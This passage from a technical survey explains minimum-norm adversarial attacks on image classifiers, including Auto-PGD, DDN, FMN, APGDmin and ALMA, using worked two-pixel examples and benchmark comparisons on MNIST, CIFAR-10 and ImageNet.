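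Each update also has momentum, adding 75% of the ordinary projected step to 25% of the previous move and then projecting again. Momentum alone wouldn't prevent a cycle. If the second pixel of the example kept alternating at a fixed step size, its swing would narrow to 60% of α but not vanish.

The step size changes only at checkpoints, which become more frequent. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either of these holds:

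- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size didn't change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Seven halvings bring the step down to ε/64.

In a two-point cycle, the loss can rise on at most half of the steps, so a long enough run of it triggers the first test. A four-point cycle with three rises and one fall would not trigger that test, because the loss rises on exactly the required 75% of steps, but the second test would catch it. Croce and Hein say they added the second test to avoid getting stuck in cycles.

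### Do cycles make PGD weaker?

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five starts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, but the average gain was modest. Mean accuracy under attack was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

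The choice of a fixed step size mattered much more on some models. Plain PGD reduced one model's accuracy to 66.79% with a step of ε/4 and to 57.31% with a step of 2ε, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 62.03%. Croce and Hein suspect that such models have misleading gradients, so very long steps work as a kind of random search.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is generally stronger than PGD. They ran both attacks for 500 iterations on the seven CIFAR models in the table above, with five random restarts for Auto-PGD. PGD was the stronger attack on five models, giving accuracy 7 to 11.5 points lower on four of them and at most 1.3 points lower on the fifth. Auto-PGD was stronger on the other two, also by at most 1.3 points.

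The large gaps are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Both papers tested Carmon2019 with cross-entropy at the same radius:

| | PGD, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 61.86% | 61.47% |
| Doldo and colleagues | 62.02% | 69.35% |

The PGD results agree, but the Auto-PGD results differ by almost 8 points. Something probably went wrong in the later Auto-PGD run, and the same fault could explain the other three large gaps. The fault is not obvious, because Doldo and colleagues used the published code. Cinà and colleagues found that Auto-PGD results vary widely between implementations, partly because the default losses differ, but the loss was the same here.

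Doldo and colleagues also argue that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, which wasted iterations repeating cycles instead of trying new starting points. Their own test suggests that the wasted iterations made little difference. When they jumped to a random start after each cycle, accuracy under attack fell by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven models. But a new start at the same step size can end in another cycle, so the test doesn't show how many adversarial examples a smaller step would have found.

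On most models, then, cycles mainly waste computation and have little effect on the estimate of robustness. In Croce and Hein's averages, Auto-PGD gains about one point with cross-entropy, and part of that gain must come from its other features.

### From a fixed radius to a distance

PGD can measure distance if a binary search sets the radius, each time trying the midpoint between the largest radius at which the attack failed and the smallest at which it succeeded.

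In the two-pixel example, where the model errs within 0.3 of (1.4, 0.6), the true minimum is 1.1. Searching between 0 and 2, with α = ε/4 each time, gives:

| Radius | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | fails |
| 1.5 | succeeds |
| 1.25 | succeeds |
| 1.125 | succeeds |
| 1.0625 | fails |
| 1.0938 | fails |
| 1.1094 | succeeds |

After seven runs the answer is within 1% of the minimum, and each further run would halve the interval. Measuring the perturbation found in each successful run can speed up the search. If an attack starts from the original image, takes steps of ε/4 and succeeds at the third step, it has changed no pixel by more than 0.75ε, so the upper end of the interval can drop to 0.75ε.

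A run may miss an adversarial example that exists, for example because it cycles. After a single such failure, the binary search discards all smaller radii and never tests them again.

The total computation depends on whether each run uses all its iterations. *PDPGD* (2021), which presents a minimum-norm attack, notes that PGD has to restart for every radius. Ten radii at 1,000 iterations each would take up to 20,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,000 for a minimum-norm attack that runs once for 1,000 iterations. Cycle detection could shorten the failed runs, which take the most computation, but Doldo and colleagues tested it only at fixed radii.

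Cinà and colleagues gave every attack at most 2,000 passes per image, including the search over the radius. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the original code for Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and the PDPGD attack took 285. Plain PGD with the same kind of search took 282 seconds, so the search doesn't have to be slow when the total number of passes is capped. The cap leaves fewer iterations for each radius, but Auto-PGD still ranked among the best attacks for finding small L∞ perturbations.

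Random restarts make this division of the budget worse. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs Auto-PGD from five starting points by default, while the original code uses one. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that the extra starts used up the passes before the search reached the smaller radii. The attack's score for closeness to the best known perturbations, where 100% is a perfect match, fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

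## Attacks that shrink and grow the limit at every step

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues proposed for the L2 norm in 2019, changes the radius after every gradient step, whereas a binary search over the radius runs a complete attack at each one. If the current image fools the model, DDN shrinks the radius by 5%. Otherwise, it increases the radius by 5%. Because a single run searches for both the direction and the distance, DDN needs no outer loop or penalty weight.

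### One step of DDN

The attack keeps a perturbation δ and a radius ε. Each iteration has five parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at the current image.
2. Move the perturbation by a step of length α along the gradient: δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the image before this step fooled the model, and by 1 + γ if it did not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε.
5. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 256 brightness levels.

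At the end, the attack returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model.

The loss affects only the direction of the perturbation, which makes cross-entropy usable again. Cross-entropy can keep increasing after the model misclassifies the image, but this can't push the image farther from the original, because the perturbation's length depends only on whether the image is misclassified. Cross-entropy gradients also vary widely in size, so the attack scales every step to length α.

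Rony and colleagues started with ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, and lowered α from 1 to 0.01 along half a cosine wave (cosine annealing). They chose γ so that the radius could fall from 1 to below 1.5/255 during a run, because image files store colour values in steps of 1/255, and a change to one value rounds to a single step if it is smaller than 1.5/255. With 100 iterations, this requires a γ of about 0.05. With 1,000 iterations, 0.005 would be enough, but they kept 0.05, so their longest runs changed the radius more coarsely than necessary.

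In the two-pixel linear example, the nearest boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.2. Without pixel limits and rounding, DDN finds the right direction in one step and then only adjusts the perturbation's length. The radius first grows to 1.05, because the original image doesn't fool the model, and then takes 33 reductions to fall below 0.2. After that, the attack alternates between failing just below 0.2 and succeeding just above it, at radii of 0.1932, 0.2029, 0.1927 and 0.2024.

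Each reduction and increase together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is 0.25% shorter than the last. By step 45 the perturbation has length 0.2004. Two steps later the radius is 0.1999 and the attack fails, so the radius grows for the second time in a row, to 0.21, and then slowly shrinks again.

### DDN against Carlini and Wagner's attack

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted versions of both attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for its full nine rounds of up to 10,000 iterations each. The times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card.

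| Images | Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean L2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.396 | 857 |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 47.6 |
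| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.469 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 5,934 |

With 100 iterations, DDN was 200 to 600 times faster. Its perturbations were 4% longer on MNIST, slightly shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on ImageNet. Running ten times as many iterations shortened them by only 2% to 6%.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about DDN than it seems. DeepFool also beat Carlini and Wagner's attack there, and its median of 0.27 was below DDN's 0.32, so Carlini and Wagner's attack probably did unusually badly on that network. DDN also had to round colour values to 256 levels, a restriction Rony and colleagues mention for no other attack. A perturbation of L2 length 0.32 spread evenly over an image's 268,203 colour values would change each by about a sixth of a level, which rounding would erase,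 so DDN had to concentrate the change in fewer values.

In targeted attacks on MNIST, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack were within 1% of each other. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack found slightly smaller perturbations than even DDN's longest runs, with a mean of 0.280 against 0.287 over all target classes.

Neither attack reliably found the smallest perturbation. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, the mean perturbation size was 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 for DDN, which failed on 0.4% of the images. Taking the smallest perturbation that these two attacks or DeepFool found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69.

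Because 100 iterations were enough, Rony and colleagues could also run DDN inside the training loop and train a network on its own nearest adversarial examples. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 67.6% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a network from Mądry and colleagues. Part of that gap is probably because the other network was trained to resist L∞ changes rather than L2 changes.

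### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends the idea to all four norms. It also replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin, estimates the starting radius from the model, and changes the radius by smaller amounts as it runs.

FMN sets the radius by one of three rules, where δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far, p is the norm in use and q its dual:

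- No success yet: ε ← ‖δ‖_p + margin / ‖∇margin‖_q
- The current image fools the model: ε ← min( (1 − γ)ε, ‖δ*‖_p )
- The current image fails, but an earlier one succeeded: ε ← (1 + γ)ε

The top rule adds the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the distance already covered. In the two-pixel example, this immediately gives the exact answer under L2, L∞ and L1. DDN, starting from a radius of 1, needed more than 30 steps to reach the same answer. The estimate as written doesn't work for L0, which has no dual norm.

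The estimate can be far off on a curved network. Where the margin is nearly flat, its gradient is tiny, and a gradient 1,000 times too small gives a radius 1,000 times too large. The cap in the middle rule limits this error. If the radius is 30 but a perturbation of length 0.8 fools the model, the next radius is at most 0.8, whereas a 5% reduction alone would leave it at 28.5.

The cap matters again near the end, when γ is very small. If the attack succeeds at a radius of 1.010 after an earlier success at 1.002, it has not found a smaller perturbation, and the cap immediately returns the radius to 1.002.

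Once FMN has set the radius ε, it moves δ against the margin's gradient by a step of L2 length α, whichever norm the attack uses. It then projects δ onto the ball of radius ε and clips the pixels to their valid range. In the two-pixel example, a step of length 1 lands on (−0.6, −0.8), and the table shows the four projections of that point.

| Norm | Projection | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
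| L2 | shorten δ to length ε | 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | clip every entry to between −ε and ε | 1/7 | (−0.143, −0.143) |
| L1 | shrink every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to ε | 0.25 | (−0.025, −0.225) |
| L0 | keep the ε largest entries and set the rest to zero | 1 | (0, −0.8) |

Under L2 and L∞ the result is already the optimum. Under L1 the perturbation doesn't yet fool the model, because 0.025 of the margin is left. The next radius is 0.25 + 0.025/4 ≈ 0.256, and after another step of length 1 the projection sets the first pixel's change to zero. The result, (0, −0.256), fools the model and is only 2.5% above the minimum. Under L0 the perturbation changes one pixel, which is the minimum, and the size of that change doesn't matter.

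### Why rescaling fails for sparse perturbations

DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly length ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that under other norms, especially sparse ones, this stops the attack from exploring nearby points and finding a good descent direction.

Rescaling doesn't work under L0 because multiplying a perturbation by a nonzero constant never changes how many entries differ from zero, so it can't bring the count down to ε. Under L1, rescaling can reach any radius, but it keeps the proportions between the entries. In the two-pixel example, the gradient always points along (3, 4), so a rescaled perturbation would stay on that line for the whole run. It would first succeed at (−0.12, −0.16), where its L1 norm is 0.28, 12% above the minimum. The L1 projection avoids this by taking the same amount off the magnitude of every entry, so the smallest entries reach zero first.

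Rescaling is also 12% worse under L∞, where the same point has a largest change of 0.16 instead of 0.143. Clipping holds the larger entry at the limit while the smaller one grows to match it.

### Why the radius goes up as well as down

Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and the perturbation already points straight at it with length 1.2. The attack then succeeds whenever the radius is above 1. The middle column below changes the radius by 10% every time. In the right-hand column the change starts near 10% and falls to 0.01% along FMN's cosine schedule,

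γ_k = γ_end + ½(γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

with K = 20 steps.

| Step | Constant 10% | Decaying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 1 | 1.0800 | 1.0807 |
| 2 | 0.9720 | 0.9753 |
| 3 | 1.0692 | 1.0675 |
| 4 | 0.9623 | 0.9710 |
| 9 | 1.0374 | 1.0288 |
| 10 | 0.9337 | 0.9774 |
| 15 | 1.0066 | 1.0040 |
| 16 | 0.9060 | 0.9943 |
| 17 | 0.9966 | 0.9998 |
| 18 | 1.0962 | 1.0023 |
| 19 | 0.9866 | 1.0016 |
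| 20 | 1.0853 | 1.0015 |

With a constant update, the radius never settles. The smallest successful radius, 1.0066, is still good because the radius drifts slowly, as it does in DDN. But most of the later steps are wasted, since no direction could succeed at 0.91 and a success at 1.09 can't improve on 1.0066. The decaying update ends within 0.2% of the boundary, and its last ten steps all stay within 3% of it.

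The radius has to shrink and grow because the perturbation's direction is usually wrong, as well as its length. If only the length were unknown, a plain binary search would be faster than either attack. The table below follows FMN on the two-pixel example under L2, this time starting from a poor adversarial example that changes only the second pixel. The radius changes by 10% and each gradient step has length 0.05.

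| Step | Radius | Perturbation | Fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | (0, −0.260) | yes |
| 1 | 0.234 | (−0.023, −0.233) | yes |
| 2 | 0.211 | (−0.040, −0.207) | no |
| 3 | 0.232 | (−0.064, −0.223) | yes |
| 4 | 0.208 | (−0.070, −0.196) | no |
| 5 | 0.229 | (−0.089, −0.211) | yes |
| 6 | 0.206 | (−0.089, −0.186) | yes |

Each gradient step adds change to the two pixels in the ratio 3 to 4, and each projection removes change in the perturbation's current ratio, in which the first pixel's share is too small. Together, the two steps move the perturbation along the boundary towards the optimum at (−0.12, −0.16). After six steps, the perturbation is 3% longer than the minimum. The movement along the boundary stops only where the gradient and the perturbation lie on the same line, which is the condition for a local optimum.

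This oscillation is deliberate, unlike the one under a penalised L∞ norm or the cycles in projected gradient descent, and γ controls its size. FMN needs to raise the radius because the attack can fail even when the ball of that radius contains adversarial examples. This happens at step 2, where the radius is 0.211 and the direction isn't good enough yet.

Carlini and Wagner's attack only ever lowers its threshold τ, so it has to optimise thoroughly at each value before treating a failure as final. In the one-dimensional example, it would lower τ from 1.2 to 1.08, fail at 0.972 and return a perturbation of about 1.08. FMN takes only one gradient step at each radius, since it can recover from a mistaken reduction in a step or two.

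FMN can start from an adversarial point, as in this example, or from the original image. To start from an adversarial point, it takes an image of another class and runs a ten-step binary search along the line to the original to find a point near the boundary. The remaining steps refine that point.

### FMN's tests under each norm

Pintor and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images for each of seven models, four trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. Every attack made at least 1,000 forward passes, or about 2,000 queries counting backward passes. They compared their attack with DDN, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary, and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which steps towards linear estimates of the boundary. Of these four, only Brendel-Bethge and FAB cover L1 and L∞, and only Brendel-Bethge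 covers L0.

The table gives the median distance for untargeted attacks at 1,000 forward passes. "Best rival" is the lowest median any of the other attacks reached on that model.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, PGD-trained | MNIST, DDN-trained | MNIST, certified training | CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10, DDN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | FMN | 7 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
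| L0 | Best rival | 7 | 8 | 15 | 94 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| L1 | FMN | 5.57 | 2.95 | 12.04 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 3.43 | 8.26 |
| L1 | Best rival | 6.26 | 3.08 | 13.16 | 5.44 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 8.62 |
| L2 | FMN | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| L2 | Best rival | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | FMN | 0.134 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 0.404 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| L∞ | Best rival | 0.138 | 0.330 | 0.227 | 0.402 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

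FMN gained most clearly under L1, where its perturbations were 4% to 20% smaller on six models and 64% smaller on the seventh. Under L∞, no difference exceeded 3%. Under L2, FMN roughly matched the best of its four rivals. It was ahead by about 3% or less on four models and by 8% on one, and it tied on another. On the MNIST model with certified training, DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN (0.79 against 0.94). Pintor and colleagues suspect that this model has noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which would disrupt FMN's early steps.

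Each figure is the best of many runs, with the settings chosen separately for each image. The researchers ran FMN twelve times per image, combining two values of γ, three step sizes and two starting points. They ran the other attacks about as many times, but gave Carlini and Wagner's attack only 250 iterations per round instead of 10,000, so these results don't show how well it does with all 10,000.

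A practitioner would normally use one setting for the whole dataset, which makes every attack's results worse. Under L0, FMN's median on the PGD-trained MNIST model rose from 9 changed entries to 33, while the Brendel-Bethge attack's rose from 8 to 152. On the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 model, the medians were 16 and 32. Under L0, FMN is therefore less sensitive to its settings than the Brendel-Bethge attack, but it is still sensitive to them.

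In the medians, a failed attack counts as an infinite distance, so FMN must have succeeded on at least half the images for every model. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no median for the model with certified training. At fixed budgets, FMN's results agreed with the best evaluations of the time, except on the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 model at an L2 budget of 0.5. FMN lowered that model's accuracy to 65.5%, compared with the 67.9% its developers had reported and the 66.4% found by the best earlier evaluation. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the difference between 66.4% and 65.5% may be due to chance.

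FMN also converged quickly. Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it found after 1,000 queries, and FMN often needed only a half or a fifth as many as its rivals. It rarely took more than 100 steps, and on many models it took between 10 and 30. DDN or Brendel-Bethge sometimes converged faster on the two PGD-trained models under L2 and L∞. Each FMN query took as little as a third of the computing time of a query in Brendel-Bethge or FAB, which solve a small optimisation problem at every step, but slightly more than a query in DDN.

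### Choosing the loss, the optimiser and the step size

The step size α is FMN's most awkward setting because the same L2 length has a different effect under each norm. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each entry by 0.018. Pintor and colleagues tried first steps of 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms but 10, 100 and 1,000 for L∞. With a step of 1,000, an average entry moves by 18 and the projection clips it to the limit. Most entries therefore end up at ε or −ε, depending on the sign of their gradient, which makes FMN under L∞ nearly a sign-gradient attack in its early steps.

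In these tests, the step fell to 0.00001 by the end of the run. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_fmn*, a wrapper for running FMN under all four norms, by default lowers the step to a hundredth of its initial size. This default suits L2, but under L∞ a first step of 1,000 would shrink only to 10, or 0.18 per entry, which is far larger than any ordinary L∞ limit.

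In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) automated these choices with a method called HO-FMN. They did not change the radius rules, which adjust only a single number, but varied how the attack updates δ. For each model, the method searches over two losses (logit margin and cross-entropy), two optimisers (ordinary gradient descent and Adam, with variants of each) and four step-size schedules. It tunes the numerical settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images and keeps the combination with the smallest median L∞ distance.

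The loss mattered far more than anything else. Averaged over nine models trained to resist attacks, accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was between 64% and 68% for every combination with the logit margin, and between 83% and 96% for every combination with cross-entropy. Adam with a schedule that cuts the step size when progress stalls was the strongest choice with the margin, leaving accuracy at 64%. With cross-entropy it was among the weakest, leaving accuracy at 96%, which would make these models look almost immune.

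Floris and colleagues don't explain why cross-entropy did so badly. DDN uses the same loss and does well under L2, so the loss can't be the whole reason.

Among the margin-based combinations, FMN's original gradient descent with a cosine schedule averaged 67%, so tuning gained about three points. The best average equals that of AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD. But with only 100 images, the sampling error for one model is nearly five points, and results for single models differ from AutoAttack's by up to seven points in either direction. Floris and colleagues call HO-FMN and AutoAttack comparable on a separate set of 1,000 images. HO-FMN also gives the whole robustness-perturbation curve.

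The best first step differed between models by a factor of 2.4 with Adam and 4.4 with gradient descent, which supports tuning it for each model. However, the search takes many extra runs, and a comparison that counts only the final run leaves them out. The published settings for gradient descent list a weight decay of about 0.9 and a momentum of about 0.01, but these two values are almost certainly swapped.

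### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

In 2026 Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin, an attack for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. It combines Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size but needs a fixed radius, with FMN, which adjusts the radius but requires the user to set the step size.

APGDmin takes its first radius from the same linear estimate as FMN. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure, it expands the radius. These changes get smaller along a cosine schedule. Under L2 and L∞, the rest of the attack, including the momentum and the checkpoints, comes from Auto-PGD with two adjustments.

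The step size now follows the radius:

α_new = α · ε_new / ε.

If the first L∞ radius is 0.03 and the step is twice the radius, as in Auto-PGD, the step is 0.06. When the radius shrinks to 0.024, the step shrinks to 0.048 and still equals the ball's width. Because the step scales with the radius, the user no longer has to pick very different step sizes for L2 and L∞.

The other adjustment changes where the search returns when a checkpoint halves the step. Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss. With a moving radius, that point is usually far from the original image, where the radius was still large, so APGDmin returns to the best adversarial example instead.

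Under L1, APGDmin uses the L1 version of Auto-PGD, which has no momentum, changes only some of the entries at each step and projects exactly onto the part of the L1 ball where all pixels are valid. FMN projects onto the ball first and clips the pixels afterwards, which can make the perturbation smaller than the radius allows. In the two-pixel example, the pixel values are 0.3 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 and a step takes the perturbation to (−0.6, −0.8). FMN's projection gives (−0.025, −0.225), but the second pixel can drop by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (−0.025, −0.1), whose L1 norm is half the radius. The exact projection gives (−0.15, −0.1), whose norm equals the radius.

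Scionis and colleagues included APGDmin in a pool of attacks from which a program assembled sets with a total of 12,000 queries per image. The program ran APGDmin with cross-entropy and with a logit margin divided by the spread between the top logits, which makes the loss independent of their scale. Counting random restarts and targeted runs, it gave APGDmin 9,000 of the 12,000 queries under L1, 7,500 under L∞ and 2,900 under L2, while FMN got none under L2 and between 300 and 1,000 under the other norms. These shares are only indirect evidence of strength, because the program rewards an attack for finding smaller perturbations per query than the rest of the set, so a strong attack that duplicates another gets no reward.

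## Adjusting the penalty weight during the search

DDN and FMN adjust the radius after every gradient step. An attack can adjust the penalty weight c in the same way, raising it while the model still classifies the input correctly and lowering it once the model misclassifies it. A single run then replaces the binary search over c that made Carlini and Wagner's attack slow.

### The penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier

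A Lagrange multiplier is the weight on a constraint at which the best solution just meets that constraint. With m(δ) for the logit margin at x + δ, an attack can search for the perturbation and the multiplier together:

δ ← δ − α · ∇(‖δ‖₂² + c · m(δ))
c ← max(c + β · m(δ), 0)

The derivative of the objective with respect to c is the margin, which the attack has already computed, so updating c takes almost no extra computation. The margin has to be able to go negative, though. Carlini and Wagner's loss cuts it off at zero, so c could rise but never fall.

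The updates settle only where the margin is zero and the gradient terms acting on δ cancel. In the two-pixel example, with a starting margin of 1 and weights (3, 4), this happens at c = 0.08 and a perturbation length of 0.2. The binary search has to find these values by trial and error.

### Why the two updates overshoot

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains why such updates tend to oscillate. The paper studies training networks under constraints, but the mechanism is the same. The multiplier adds up all past violations, so after a long stretch of failure it is far too large and takes time to come down.

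In this run of the two-pixel example, both step sizes are 0.1 and δ and c start at zero. If each update uses the values from the previous step, the perturbation crosses the boundary at step 4. By then c has reached 0.305, almost four times the right value, and the perturbation keeps growing to more than twice the necessary length. The table lists the lengths at which it switches between growing and shrinking.

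| Order of updates | High | Low | High | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| c first, then δ with the new c | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The simultaneous version never converges. Near the solution, its swings grow by about 2.5% per step and stay bounded only because c can't be negative. Updating c first makes the swings shrink by about 11% per step. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a similar result for a simple class of two-player games, in which simultaneous updates diverge and alternating ones stay bounded. If the multiplier is updated more slowly, with β = 0.02, even the simultaneous version converges.

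Adding momentum to the multiplier doesn't solve the problem. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned several popular optimisers on a small classification task, but only their own method reached the correct multipliers. It adds a term proportional to the latest change in the (averaged) violation. This term is negative while the margin is falling, so c starts to grow more slowly before the perturbation reaches the boundary.

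The augmented Lagrangian method damps the swings by adding a penalty that grows faster than the margin. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that, for equality constraints, dual optimistic ascent and the augmented Lagrangian method can produce exactly the same sequence of solutions. Misclassification is an inequality constraint, for which the paper gives a similar link only as a conjecture.

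### ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack

The textbook form of the method adds ½ρm² to the objective, minimises the whole expression, replaces c with c + ρm and repeats. With ρ = 1 and c = 0 at the start, the two-pixel example gives lengths of 0.185, 0.1989 and 0.1999 in the first three rounds. This form needs no search over c, but every round requires a full optimisation.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) found the textbook form too slow to compete with attacks that need only a few hundred iterations. Their attack, ALMA, therefore updates c and then the perturbation in every iteration. It measures success by y, the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 6 and 4 and the correct class has the highest, y is 3/5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change y.

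The attack minimises the distance plus this penalty:

P(y) = c·y + c·ρ·y² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0
P(y) = c·y / (1 − ρy) if y < 0

The new value of c is the slope of P at the current y. With c and ρ both 1, the slope is 2.125 at y = 0.5, 1 at the boundary and 0.44 at y = −0.5. So c rises after a failure, stays the same at the boundary and falls after a success. A more common penalty would raise c only to 1.5 at y = 0.5. Rony and colleagues found this increase too slow, because the attack then had to increase ρ instead, which led to larger perturbations.

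Updating c so often makes it spike. If y stayed at 0.5 for ten iterations, c would climb from 1 to about 1,150. ALMA smooths the updates by adding 90% of the old c to 10% of the new value, which would leave c at 2.8 after the same ten iterations. On one MNIST digit, smoothing cut the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. With only 100 iterations, c has less time to adapt, so ALMA weights the old and new values equally.

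Every ten iterations, the attack multiplies the other parameter, ρ, by 1.2, but only if it has found no adversarial example yet and y has fallen by less than 5%.

ALMA chooses the initial step size for each image so that the first step covers a set distance, such as 0.1 under L2 or 0.5 under L1. Rony and colleagues suggest setting this distance to about a tenth of the perturbation size one expects to find. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

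### ALMA's results

The table gives the geometric mean of the median distances over four MNIST models, three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. Most of the models were trained to resist attacks. A dash means that the attack doesn't cover that norm.

| Norm and images | ALMA, 100 iterations | ALMA, 1,000 | DDN, 1,000 | FMN, 1,000 | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 2.38 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.77 | no median |
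| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| L1, MNIST | 11.45 | 7.16 | – | 7.34 | – |
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 4.31 | 3.69 | – | 3.54 | – |
| L1, ImageNet | 19.79 | 12.10 | – | 7.58 | – |

With 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 queries, ALMA succeeded on every image in all six rows. Carlini and Wagner's attack used between 135,000 and 172,000 queries. It has no MNIST median because it fooled one model, a network with certified training, on only 3% of the images. Against that model, running ALMA for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 reduced its median L2 distance from 4.96 to 1.26, still higher than DDN's 0.97.

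Under L1, ALMA was clearly worse than FMN on ImageNet. On the model trained against L2 attacks, FMN's median perturbation size was 30.5, compared with 40.4 for ALMA. Both attacks succeeded every time on that model, so the trade-off that Rony and colleagues describe, in which FMN reaches lower medians but fails more often, doesn't explain the gap.

ALMA's main advantage is that it works with almost any distance that has a usable gradient. Rony and colleagues also ran it with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by another network. For comparison, they used the last two distances in Carlini and Wagner's penalty method. Under CIEDE2000, ALMA found smaller changes on both CIFAR-10 (0.78 against 0.93) and ImageNet (0.63 against 1.39), with less than a fifth of the queries. Under LPIPS,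 the penalty method did better on CIFAR-10 and on the two attack-trained ImageNet models, while ALMA did about ten times better on the ordinary ImageNet model.

They did not try L∞, whose gradient acts on only one entry at a time. A better rule for c doesn't remove that problem.

### PDGD and its two players

In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau describe the search as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation to minimize a weighted sum of the norm and the loss, and the other chooses the weights to penalize perturbations that fail to fool the classifier. In their basic attack, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), the weights on the norm and the loss always add up to 1. The penalty weight c is the loss weight divided by the norm weight.

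Unlike ALMA, PDGD changes c according to whether the model misclassifies the input, regardless of the margin. The printed formula reverses this condition, but the text is clear. The update adds to the logarithm of the weight, so it multiplies the weight itself and can't make it negative. A step of 0.1 multiplies the loss weight by about 1.105 before the two weights are rescaled. A moving average smooths the result, and the step for the weights shrinks to a tenth of its initial size over the run.

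The perturbation player needs a gradient, so it uses the smooth loss log(1 + e^margin). The two players therefore optimise different functions, and Matyasko and Chau acknowledge that such a game guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium than the usual one. This is less of a problem because the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the search.

The paper that introduces PDGD acknowledges that the attack converges slowly on norms with kinks, such as L1, because it has to use subgradients, and that it has no gradient to follow under L0. The paper's second attack, PDPGD, replaces the gradient of the norm with a proximal step.

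### The proximal step

PDPGD first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which leads to some point v. It then moves to the point u that minimises

w · ‖u‖ + ½ ‖u − v‖₂².

The first term penalizes a large norm, and the second penalizes distance from v. The weight w is the step size divided by c, so the norm term has less influence while the attack is failing.

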